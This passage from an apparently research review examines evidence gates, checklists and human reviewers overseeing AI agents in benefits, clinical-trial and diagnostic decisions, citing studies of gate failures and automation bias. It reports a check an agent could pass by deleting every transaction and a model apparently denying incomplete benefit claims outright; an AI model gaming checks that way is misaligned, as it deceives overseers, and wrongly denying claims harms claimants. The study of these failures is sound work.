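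The model in that example, Llama-3.1-8B, had proposed reading the login records every time. When it was allowed to decide when to stop, it chose another check in all 3,389 decisions, even when the prompt showed a probability above 0.999 and stated that no checks were left. Letting the software end the investigation raised the model's success rate from zero to 91.7%. The same software with no language model also reached 91.7%.

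Two stronger models reached 100% when the software chose the checks but the model chose when to stop, because they waited for evidence that confirmed the cause directly. HESP had sometimes stopped after only ruling out the alternatives. The tests used a simulated network, and the probabilities came from the same simulator, so HESP might do much worse on a real network.

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) also uses probabilities. Its system, GLEAN, has a model rate how well each step of a diagnosis follows clinical guidelines. Software adds up the ratings and uses past cases to convert the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right. For three diseases, GLEAN's AUROC was above 0.94. Without the guidelines, the model's ratings didn't significantly separate runs heading for a right diagnosis from runs heading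 for a wrong one.

Khosravi and Huo rebuilt these three systems for their own tasks, with the same model, requirements and checks.

| System | Unsupported conclusions | Conclusions its own checks had not established | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed agent, no gate | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 |
| GLEAN | 14.4% | 14.6% | 35.0 |
| Proof-or-Stop | 0% | 0% | 52.0 |
| HESP | 0% | 11.7% | 59.2 |
| PRIME with guidance | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
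| PRIME with completion | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |

Proof-or-Stop outscored PRIME without completion because it kept pushing the agent towards the strongest conclusion, although it needed more than twice as many model calls. GLEAN judged the agent's finished work without a gate. It accepted 311 of the 338 supported conclusions, but also 69 of the 128 unsupported ones. It is a useful filter, but it can't guarantee that any single conclusion is supported.

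HESP matched PRIME's best score, but on 11.7% of tasks it reported a conclusion that was probable but not yet established. Those conclusions were all correct because HESP had learned from similar tasks how often each condition holds. When the researchers replaced those rates with a uniform assumption, HESP reported unsupported conclusions on 5.0% of tasks. HESP was reporting what was probable, as does the system that denies every claim with 90% confidence, though HESP had far better evidence. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed the premature conclusions, but HESP then had to read more fields and scored lower on tight budgets.

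These comparisons favour PRIME somewhat. Its developers designed the tasks around alternative combinations of checks, and they had to adapt the other systems to fit. HESP, for instance, ran without its original probability tables, and GLEAN without additional guidelines.

### What a gate guarantees

PRIME guarantees only that every conclusion it reports has at least one complete combination in the record. This holds in every run, whatever the model, the prompt or the agent's behaviour, and an auditor can confirm it from the list and the record without rerunning the agent.

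The guarantee doesn't make the conclusion true. If the gate and the templates work as designed, Khosravi and Huo prove that

P(unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(wrong requirements) + P(wrong result in the record)

If the requirements were wrong in 2% of cases and a recorded result was wrong in 1%, at most 3% of cases could end in an unjustified conclusion. When a model's judgments of text are recorded as results, its mistakes count as wrong results, and the gate can't correct them. ECT has the same limit. Liu notes that its hashes reveal a changed record, but faulty software could still write a false record that is consistent. In the pay-cut case, a gate would accept the employer's false letter if the checklist treated such a letter as proof.

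A gate also does not guarantee that the agent will reach a conclusion. With completion, PRIME always reaches the strongest supported conclusion if the requirements are correct, the checks are exact, their locations are known and the budget covers every relevant check. A budget that covers only one combination of checks that would establish that conclusion may not be enough. In one of Khosravi and Huo's examples, two checks would have established the middle of three conclusions. PRIME had a budget of three checks and used all three on the strongest conclusion, which turned out to be unsupported, so it could report only the weakest.

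A gate also can't enforce a requirement that nobody knows how to test in code. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) added coded checks to Claude Opus 4.8 as it controlled a simulated car. On single attempts, the agent succeeded 90% of the time on tasks that tested whether it admitted that something was unavailable, and 50% of the time on ambiguous requests. Code could check whether the agent had asked the driver a question, but not whether it should have. There were only ten tasks of each kind, and each attempt used 362,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for the organisers' baseline.

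Even a well-designed gate can stop working as the records around it change. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes a stale gate, which rejects good work because its reference data are old, from a hollow one, which still runs but no longer checks anything. People complain about a stale gate, but a hollow one can go unnoticed. For example, a gate that requires an entry in the objection field of a benefits file would become hollow if a new intake form filled that field with "not stated" by default, because every file would then pass.

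## Writing the checklist, and how it can be wrong

Before a gate can enforce a checklist, someone has to turn a legal or clinical rule into items that software, a model or a person can check. This translation can be wrong even if all the software works, and the gate then repeats the error in every case it checks.

### From a rule to items

Nobody can check "the pay cut must be unreasonable" just by looking at a record. The Colorado statute breaks this requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the cut applied to everyone in similar jobs. Some of those questions must be broken down again. For example, to work out how large the cut was, the office needs the old rate, the new rate and the date of the change. The process ends with three kinds of checklist item.

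| Kind of item | Pay-cut example | Who decides | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | The new hourly rate is lower than the old one | Software, from fields in the record | Test cases with known answers, including blank and contradictory fields |
| Reading | A message from the worker objects to the cut | A model or a clerk, who quotes the words | Software confirms the quotation, a second reader answers the same question, and staff check a sample |
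| Judgement | The cut was unreasonable | An adjudicator, who records a reason | Second opinions, appeals and comparison with similar cases |

Software can calculate the size of the cut and compare the new rate with local pay, but it can't determine whether the cut is unreasonable. An office could define "unreasonable" as any cut above 20%, but that would replace the legal test, because the statute requires the agency to weigh several factors. For a judgement item, code can check only that an adjudicator has considered each factor and recorded a finding.

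The kind of checklist item depends partly on how the office collects its facts. If the intake form asked "Did you object to the cut, and when?", software could read the answer and nobody would have to search the letters for an objection. But the answer would show only that the worker says she objected, so if the employer denies it, an adjudicator has to decide whom to believe.

Besides its question, a usable item therefore needs to specify what evidence counts and what to do if the evidence is disputed or missing. The item for the worker's objection might read: "The worker objected to the cut. Accept a dated message, a signed statement or a note of a conversation. If the employer disputes it, refer the claim to an adjudicator. If there is no evidence either way, ask the worker, and do not mark the item false." Without the last sentence, software could treat missing evidence as a failed requirement.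 Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did this when it denied so many incomplete claims in the Colorado test.

### When a model reads the text

In the PRIME tests described so far, code looked up every fact, so the evidence record was always true. Khosravi and Huo also ran 240 tasks in which Qwen2.5-32B had to judge passages from clinical trial registrations and security advisories. For a trial, it read the eligibility criteria and judged whether the trial took only adults, took only one sex, and accepted healthy volunteers. The registry stores those answers in separate fields, which the researchers hid from the model and used for scoring. The model had to support each judgement with a quotation, and the software rejected any quotation that didn't appear word for word in the passage.

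| Set-up | Unsupported conclusions | Score | Judgements accepted | Accepted judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed agent, no gate | 4.2% | 58.5 | 210 | 9.5% |
| Gate only | 1.7% | 47.4 | 151 | 13.2% |
| Gate and guidance | 4.6% | 57.5 | 298 | 10.1% |
| Gate, guidance and a second reading | 0.8% | 55.1 | 222 | 2.7% |

With guidance, PRIME did no better than the agent without a gate. The gate worked as designed, since each of the 11 unsupported conclusions had a complete combination of checks in the record, but at least one of those checks recorded a wrong judgement. Guidance led the agent to look for more facts and make about twice as many judgements as with the gate alone, so more mistakes reached the record.

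The quotation rule stopped 72 of the model's 370 judgements, but 30 wrong ones got through with genuine quotations.

For the second reading, the researchers gave the same model only the condition and the passage in a new conversation, without its first answer or quotation. The software accepted a judgement only if the two answers agreed. This stopped 19 of 25 wrong judgements and cut the unsupported conclusions from 11 to 2. It also stopped 46 of 262 correct judgements, which lowered the average score by 2.4 points. The total loss comes to 64 points for each of the nine unsupported conclusions prevented, about what PRIME's scoring gives for a correct conclusion of middling strength. The second reading is worth having if an unsupported conclusion does at least that much harm, as a wrong denial of benefits probably would.

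The second reading caught all 12 wrong judgements about trials but only 7 of 13 about security advisories. A model that misreads a passage once may well misread it the same way again. The test used only Qwen2.5-32B, so the rates could be quite different for a stronger model or for two different models checking each other.

*Bounded Loops* proves that if work must pass both an existing check and a new one of this sort, the new check can't increase the number of bad results accepted, however poor it is. This is because anything that passes both has already passed the first. The only errors the new check can add are wrong refusals. An office could therefore add a model's reading to a coded item without risking more wrong acceptances, but it should count how many good cases the model holds up. If passing either check were enough, the new check could add wrong acceptances but not wrong refusals.

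A model may also interpret the same item differently from one case to the next. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in marking essays, summaries and other texts. Its system, RULERS, works in three stages.

1. A model turns a written marking guide, or rubric, into a checklist, with a description of each score and a rule for what evidence each item needs. Software stores a hash of the result and reuses the same version for every text.
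2. The model marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the citations against the text under the rule for that item.
3. Software adjusts the scores to match the way people use the scale, based on 200 texts that people have marked.

On one set of student essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human markers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.458 when it simply gave a score and 0.708 with RULERS. Adding a similar score adjustment to the simple method raised its agreement to 0.541, so the adjustment accounts for about a third of the gain. RULERS' agreement with the markers fell to 0.677 when the model reinterpreted the rubric each time, and to 0.683 without the evidence checks. Both drops are within the margin of error, but the same changes also lowered agreement on the other three datasets, so fixing the interpretation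 of the rubric and checking the evidence probably each help a little.

RULERS would need changes before it could judge whether evidence is sufficient. It combines the n items for a quality such as organisation into an average:

μ = Σ d / 2n

Here d is the mark for each item. Nine items marked 2 and one marked 0 give 0.9, which is reasonable for an essay, where strengths can make up for a weakness. But a benefits file that satisfies nine requirements and contains nothing about the tenth is still insufficient. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that locking a vague or incomplete rubric leaves it vague or incomplete.

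### A requirement left out

Khosravi and Huo tested a checklist that a model wrote from a real law. US regulations require the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results, usually within a year of the trial's main completion date. Sponsors can extend the deadline by filing a certification. The checklist had to support three conclusions of increasing strength: that the sponsor must report a trial's results, that the results are due, and that the sponsor submitted them late.

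Qwen2.5-32B wrote several candidate checklists from the relevant sections of the regulation and a catalogue of the registry's fields. The researchers compared each checklist's verdicts on 600 registrations with those of an independent website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker. The best checklist agreed with the website on 42% of them. After the researchers showed the model 12 of the disagreements, its best revision agreed on 71%. They then applied that version, without further changes, to 1,999 registrations from other sponsors.

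A script following the checklist reached a conclusion on 92.4% of the registrations, and 70 of its conclusions were stronger than the tracker's verdict. In 55 of those 70 cases, the sponsor had filed a certification. The checklist had no item for certifications, although the sections the model was given include the extensions. The software would therefore report that results were due or late for a trial with a valid extension, even if every item was correct.

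Applying the faulty list more thoroughly produced more errors. On a subset of 600 registrations, the agent usually stopped at the weakest conclusion, and PRIME without completion overstated 0.3% of cases. With completion, the software carried out the remaining checks and reached the strongest conclusion the list allowed, which was sometimes one the law didn't allow, and the rate rose to 3.2%.

The checklist also left out the exclusions for phase 1 and feasibility studies, and the requirement that a trial be connected to the United States. These omissions couldn't show up as errors because the test included only trials that the tracker already followed. Similarly, an office that tested its pay-cut checklist only on genuine pay-cut claims would never find out whether the checklist wrongly accepts other claims.

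A second checklist, which Claude wrote as code, did better on the cases it could classify, agreeing with the tracker on 518 of 526. Six of the eight disagreements concerned deadlines that had passed in the previous 30 days. The tracker allows a grace period for these and the checklist doesn't, so the tracker isn't necessarily right. The researchers had also tried four readings of the deadline rules and kept the one that agreed best with the tracker. This is a risky way to interpret a law, because a checklist can agree with the tracker by copying its mistakes.

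Neither checklist's test settles what a blank record means. Of the trials used to develop the second checklist, 80 had no submitted results. The tracker treated the absence of a submission as proof that the sponsor hadn't reported. The software would only label the results as due, because the checklist required a submission date before it could label a submission late. Khosravi and Huo point out that an organisation that wants to make the same inference as the tracker would have to add it to the checklist as an item. That would at least make the assumption explicit, so that someone could challenge it.

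### Measurable stand-ins

A checklist can include every requirement and still test the wrong thing if its writer replaces something hard to check with something easy to count. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, found this problem in a test using questions about Mexican financial regulation. The developers counted a question as "covered" if the search returned at least one passage above a similarity threshold. One change to the system raised coverage from 25 to 44 of 50 questions, but the number whose evidence contained the answer rose by only one.

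In a later audit of 135 covered questions, 98 had all the facts needed for the answer, 13 had some and 22 had none. The auditors set aside the other two as badly constructed. For several questions about a Mexican interbank interest rate, the retrieved rate notices were for the wrong date but looked very similar to the right ones.

Models assigned the labels, and no human expert has validated them. Software confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the passages. But a second model tried to overturn only the labels of partial or missing support, so labels that overstated the support were less likely to be caught, and the audit may understate the problem.

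*Bounded Loops* defends simple stand-ins. It describes a catalogue of 69 agent tasks, each with a check that determines when the work is done, and none of the checks uses a model. The table shows how the catalogue handles four requirements that seem to need judgement.

| Requirement | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| The objective is measurable | It has a numeric target, a unit and a date |
| The prose is readable | Sentences average 25 words or fewer |
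| The runbook (a guide to operating a system) is complete | Seven headings are present, each with content under it |
| The privacy policy is complete | Six required phrases appear in the text |

The paper defends coded checks by arguing that someone still exercises judgement when writing the check. Whoever writes it sets the standard once, in a form that others can audit, whereas a model judging each attempt would decide afresh every time and leave no record of the standard it applied. Anyone can also rerun a coded check and get the same verdict.

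This is a good argument for writing the standard down, but a written standard can still be a bad one. A runbook could have all seven headings and give dangerously wrong instructions under each, and a page of short sentences can be incomprehensible. The paper calls the sentence-length rule "a proxy and nothing more". Proxies are especially weak when an agent can retry until it passes, because splitting sentences in half is easier than explaining something clearly. It would be more honest to name such an item after what it measures. "Has the seven required sections" is a useful coded item, and "is complete" can remain a judgement for a person.

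Some of the catalogue's checks passed work that contained nothing. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check tested that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The instructions forbade deleting anything, but the check didn't test for it. The fix was to require that the original transactions still be there.

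Another check was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched a document for citations to the law reports on a reference list and then verified each one it found. The invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100" passed because its law report wasn't on the list. A check for objections that searched for a few set phrases would similarly miss a worker's objection if it used other words. It could also count "I do not object" as an objection, just as one of the catalogue's checks accepted a required phrase inside a denial.

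Testing found 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. Reviewers probably missed many because each line was correct by itself. For example, it is true that debits should equal credits and that transactions should have categories.

### Are written rules too brittle?

Critics of checklists can point to the legal expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which encoded the law as if-then rules. Those systems handled cases that fitted their rules, but struggled with words such as "reasonable" and with facts their designers hadn't foreseen. A pay-cut checklist could fail in the same way. If the worker's union representative objected for her, a checklist that accepts only messages from the worker would leave the item about her objection open, although an adjudicator might recognise the objection at once. If the employer kept her hourly rate but doubled her unpaid duties, an item that only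 compares hourly rates would show no cut.

In the clinical trial test, for example, Claude's checklist identified 879 trials as covered by the rule and due to report, but it couldn't classify 353 of them because the code couldn't read a field it needed, such as a start date that gave a month but no day. That would rarely have stopped a person from classifying the trial.

The usual reply is that people can inspect, test and correct a written rule. The same experiment supports this, because Khosravi and Huo could trace most of the first checklist's errors to one missing item, which a programmer could add. People can correct a model's instructions too, but the correction may change other answers unexpectedly, and checking its effects means running the model again on many cases. However, Khosravi and Huo don't report adding the missing item and repeating the test, so their experiment doesn't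 show that the repair would work.

The reply also depends on someone looking for faults, and the 47 defects had been open to inspection all along. A later correction also doesn't help a worker who has already lost her benefits.

The harm from brittleness depends on what happens when a case doesn't fit the list. The unreadable dates stopped the software from reaching a conclusion, which would have made more work for people but wouldn't have led to anyone being wrongly accused of reporting late. The missing extension led to wrong conclusions because the list had no item for that exception, and a gate can detect only unanswered items, not missing ones. The safest design therefore sends any case with an unanswered item to a person, accepts several kinds of evidence for the same fact, and lets an adjudicator record that a case falls outside the list. A language model, which early expert systems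 lacked, could now help by reading untidy letters and flagging facts that match no item, but it shouldn't be able to waive an item on its own.

### Testing, versions and revision

The writer should check the list against the law or guidance it is based on before trying it on test cases. For each provision, the writer notes which item covers it or why none is needed. This check would have immediately exposed the missing extensions in the clinical trial example. Two people could also write the list separately and compare their versions.

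The office then needs test cases for each item. For the objection, these would include a clear objection, a clear acceptance, a vague complaint, "I do not object", an objection from a union representative, a blank field, and a field that contains "not stated". The office should also test claims that fall outside the rule, to catch the kind of error that the clinical trial test couldn't.

*Bounded Loops* offers a way to produce more cases, which is to damage work that a check has correctly accepted and see whether the check still accepts it, then make harmless changes to the original work and see whether the check wrongly rejects it. Both errors need to be counted because a checklist item that rejects everything would never accept bad work. Over-strict items may also be harder for the people who write them to notice. Of six defects that the researchers found by hand, four let bad work through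 and two rejected good work. The documentation mentioned three of the four but neither of the two. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible, because people who write a check tend to think about what it should catch.

Some test cases should stay hidden from whoever repairs the list, because repairs can fit the known cases and still miss new ones. After the catalogue's defects were fixed, its checks accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. The researchers then tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, which accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged work.

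Each version of a checklist needs a number, a hash and the dates on which it applied, and every decision should record the version it used. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a past decision followed the rules in force at the time. Reference answers need dates too. In the MexRegQA audit, Hu and colleagues found an answer key that still had an old tax amount after the law changed. All four models gave the current figure and were marked wrong.

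When a decision turns out to be wrong, the office should first work out whether the list lacked a requirement, a coded check failed, a reader misread the text, or an adjudicator judged badly. The fix depends on the cause. Rewriting the list, for example, won't help if a model misread a letter. The office then adds the failed case to the test set and reruns the older cases to see whether the correction has broken anything. A new version should apply to an open claim only if someone other than the person deciding that claim has approved the change.

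The office can also search its evidence records for earlier decisions that relied on the faulty item and reopen them. It shouldn't wait for complaints, because appeals mostly reveal wrong denials. A worker who wrongly receives benefits has no reason to appeal, so finding those errors requires checking a random sample of approvals. Hong and colleagues recommend regular reviews and spot checks because people can learn what a fixed rubric rewards. Once claimants' advisers know which phrase satisfies the objection item, it will start to appear in letters whether or not the worker objected.

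## What human reviewers add and where they fail

A well-tested checklist still leaves work for people. Before software enforces the list, someone with authority to interpret the law has to approve it, including whether it should require that a worker objected to a pay cut. Adjudicators settle questions that code can't, such as whether the cut was unreasonable or whose account to believe. When a file comes back marked "objection: no record", someone has to ask the worker and then decide the claim.

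A mistake in approving the checklist affects every later claim, but approval is needed only occasionally, and several people can take their time over it. Individual claims arrive in large numbers, often with a suggested answer attached, and a tired reviewer can accept that answer without checking it.

### How far reviewers agree

Checklist items that need judgement are useful only if two competent people would usually fill them in the same way. In Saha and Shukla (2026), *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, two researchers independently read the security policies of two organisations and marked whether the policies covered each of 1,007 standard requirements fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other.

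The two readers mostly disagreed about whether coverage was full or partial. For example, a policy might require regular reviews of who can access a system without naming anyone to carry them out. Both readers would find the relevant sentence but might disagree about whether it was enough. An office with only one reviewer per file would never discover such disagreements.

Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, compared how people and models fill in STROBE, a checklist that medical journals already use. It lists 22 items that a report of an observational study should contain, such as its objectives and how it handled missing data. Five human reviewers of varying seniority and two models, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each marked 17 rheumatology articles "yes", "no" or "not applicable" on every item. The researchers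 also collected the checklists that the articles' authors had filled in.

Overall agreement was 85.0%. Bilgin and colleagues also report a score called AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

AC1 was 0.826, so chance agreement must have been about 0.14. With three possible marks, chance agreement is half the sum of π(1 − π), where π is each mark's share of the total. This implies that one mark, presumably "yes", made up about 84% of the total. A reviewer who ticked "yes" every time without reading anything would therefore have agreed with the others about as often as they agreed with one another. The high share of "yes" marks is not very surprising, because the articles came from leading journals that require the checklist.

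Agreement varied by item. Both models agreed perfectly with all the reviewers and authors on whether an article had an informative abstract, stated its objectives and discussed its limitations. But Gemini's agreement with the senior reviewer was −0.252, worse than chance, on whether the article explained how it handled participants who dropped out.

Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models looked for an explicit statement, while an experienced reader could work out the answer from a table or flowchart. That is plausible, but the researchers had also told the models not to infer missing details, so the models may just have followed instructions. Two adjudicators could similarly disagree about whether quitting within a week implies an objection, unless the checklist specifies whether an inference counts.

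The models sometimes agreed with the senior reviewer more than the articles' own authors did. On whether an article reported sensitivity analyses, which test how much the results depend on particular assumptions, the models agreed moderately with the senior reviewer but barely with the authors (agreement scores of 0.071 to 0.272). Junior reviewers mostly sided with the authors. Bilgin and colleagues therefore suggest using models to double-check the checklists that authors fill in about their own work. A benefits office could do the same with employers' forms. But with only 17 articles and one run per model, the scores for single items are very uncertain.

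### Doctors given wrong advice

Reviewers also have to notice when a model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial that tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

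Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

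If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording doctors' answers before showing them any advice. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the response and sources from CORA, a retrieval system running on the open model Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported CORA's response and could then change their own answer.

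CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But the results differed greatly depending on whether a doctor thought the sources supported CORA.

| Situation | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
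| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When doctors thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This doesn't prove that the citations caused the change, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it, although the researchers repeatedly asked the doctors to judge the sources separately from the answer.

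The result still matters for any system that asks reviewers to check quotations. In the PRIME tests, wrong judgements entered the evidence record with real quotations attached. A reviewer who sees a real quotation next to a wrong conclusion may accept the conclusion too.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was right and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and no language model was involved, so these results don't predict how often radiologists would accept a current model's mistakes.

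### Whether explanations and warnings help

One way to help reviewers is to show them the model's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

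| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over working alone.

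Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures don't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The group that saw the reasoning also received correct advice more often, since GPT-4 was most accurate in that format. This group's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the advice. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, which also left fewer cases to compare.

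Showing reviewers alternatives may not make them more careful. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice in GPT-4's ranked list much more often than they followed a wrong single diagnosis. However, GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, between four and seven per format, so the difference may partly reflect which mistakes it made.

Earlier research helps explain these mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises findings that explanations can increase overreliance, but can reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A convincing argument for a diagnosis may not make the scan easier to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

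Warnings have done better in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious planted errors in three of them. The researchers told a randomly chosen group how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks. For each case, this group also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

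The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for the gain. A traffic light could also do harm if all three models miss the same error, because a green light would give the physician another reason to accept the error.

Another option is to make reviewers decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this also reduces overreliance. It can't prevent overreliance completely, because the doctors in the dermatology study abandoned the right answer after they had recorded it.

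### A verdict, a score or a list of gaps

Suppose a system wrongly recommends approving the pay-cut claim. A reviewer who sees only "eligible" has to check the whole file against the law to find the problem. Adding "92% confidence" doesn't help her find the missing objection, and the high number may encourage her to skip the check.

A list of established and missing facts gives the reviewer much less to do. It might quote the old and new pay rates, then state that the file has no record of an objection. She can search the letters to confirm this. That is far easier than deciding the claim from scratch, so the earlier research on explanations suggests that it should reduce overreliance. Afane and colleagues argue similarly, citing evidence that people can override wrong outputs when a system signals its uncertainty clearly. They count a named missing fact as such a signal.

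This is still a prediction, because none of these trials gave reviewers a list of missing evidence. The closest test is the Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, where drafted follow-up questions did not measurably help adjudicators.

Saha and Shukla asked experts to rate lists of gaps. Their system, PACE, finds relevant passages in an organisation's policies, judges whether they cover a requirement, and lists anything missing. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the correctness of these lists 4.3 on average for one organisation and 4.1 for the other. They rated the suggested improvements lower, at 3.7 and 3.5. This is a good sign that a model can write accurate lists, but the experts weren't using them to make decisions, so we can't tell whether the lists would have prevented any mistakes.

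A direct test would give adjudicators the same files with a verdict alone, a verdict and a score, or a list of gaps, then count wrong decisions and minutes spent. Some of the lists should leave out a requirement, because people who use automated aids make errors of omission, missing problems the aid didn't flag. A reviewer who sees every item ticked may be less likely to notice that the list has no item for a legal exception, such as the extensions missing from the clinical trial checklist.

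### Deciding which cases skip review

Reviewers have limited time, and having to check everything can make them worse at reviewing. Qiu and colleagues warn that clinicians who must verify every case develop "alert fatigue" and start dismissing warnings by reflex. They propose a protocol that lets some diagnoses through without review, but only after the system has passed a test on the hospital's own cases.

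The hospital makes three choices in advance. In the main version, it plans to accept half of the cases without review, requires at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses to be correct, and wants 95% confidence that they meet this target. It then follows these steps.

1. The agent diagnoses 120 to 300 local patients whose true diagnoses are known. A model scores the evidence behind each diagnosis without seeing the diagnosis itself.
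2. Software ranks the cases by score and fixes the threshold at the score that separates the top half from the rest. It will compare every future patient with this threshold, not with the other patients that day.
3. The hospital counts the correct diagnoses in the top half and calculates a lower confidence bound for their accuracy. If the bound is at least 95%, future cases that reach the threshold skip review.
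4. If the bound is too low, the agent repeats each consultation five times. Software ranks the cases by how closely the five diagnoses agree, and the hospital applies the same test. Any case without a consensus goes to a clinician.
5. If five runs also fail the test, clinicians review every case.

A clinic that needs answers in real time would skip the five consultations, which would take too long, and go straight from a failed single run to full review.

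The hospital uses the lower bound because a small sample can look better than the system really is. If m is the number of accepted cases and p̂ is the share that are correct, the bound is

L = [p̂ + z²/2m − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose a hospital tests 300 cases and accepts 150, of which 147 are correct. Then p̂ is 0.98, and

L = (0.98 + 0.0090 − 0.0209) / 1.0180 = 0.951

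The system just passes. With one more error, the accuracy in the sample would still be 97.3%, but the bound would drop to 94.2% and the system would fail. A smaller sample of 60 accepted cases would fail with a single error, because the bound would be 92.9%. Even with no errors, a sample needs at least 52 accepted cases to pass.

This formula, the Wilson bound, is an approximation and is slightly lenient here. If the agent's true accuracy were exactly 95%, it would get 52 cases in a row right about 6.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. An exact calculation requires 59 correct cases in a row, the figure given earlier for checking high-confidence answers. The protocol also gives a system two chances to pass on the same cases, which could raise the risk of wrongly approving it to 10%. Qiu and colleagues calculate that correcting for this would require 73 accepted cases with no errors.

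The protocol was tested by randomly dividing each group of cases into local cases and test cases 200 times. The table shows how often each outcome occurred. The last column gives the number of trials in which the protocol approved a system whose accuracy on the test cases fell short of the target.

| Cases | Single run approved | Five runs approved | Full review | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
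| Common acute conditions | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 17.5% | 82.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 28.0% | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Mixed specialties (target lowered to 90%) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The protocol usually stopped the agent where it should have. When the researchers removed the scans or the radiologists' conclusions from the liver records, at least 98.5% of trials ended in full review. The strict 95% confidence level was important. At about 84%, the protocol approved the system in 22.5% of trials on the records without radiologists' conclusions, and accuracy was below the target every time.

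Even when the protocol works, a 95% target allows one in twenty accepted patients to receive a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks. Raising the target to 98% sent more than 85% of the trials to full review for both common acute conditions and abdominal pain, because 300 local cases were too few to establish that accuracy. The test also covers only the mix of patients in the local sample. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring errors after launch and returning to full review if they increase.

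Full review is the safe fallback only if clinicians have time to do it properly, and the study didn't measure their time. The small agent was right in fewer than half of the mixed-specialty cases, so checking its diagnoses could easily take longer than working without it.

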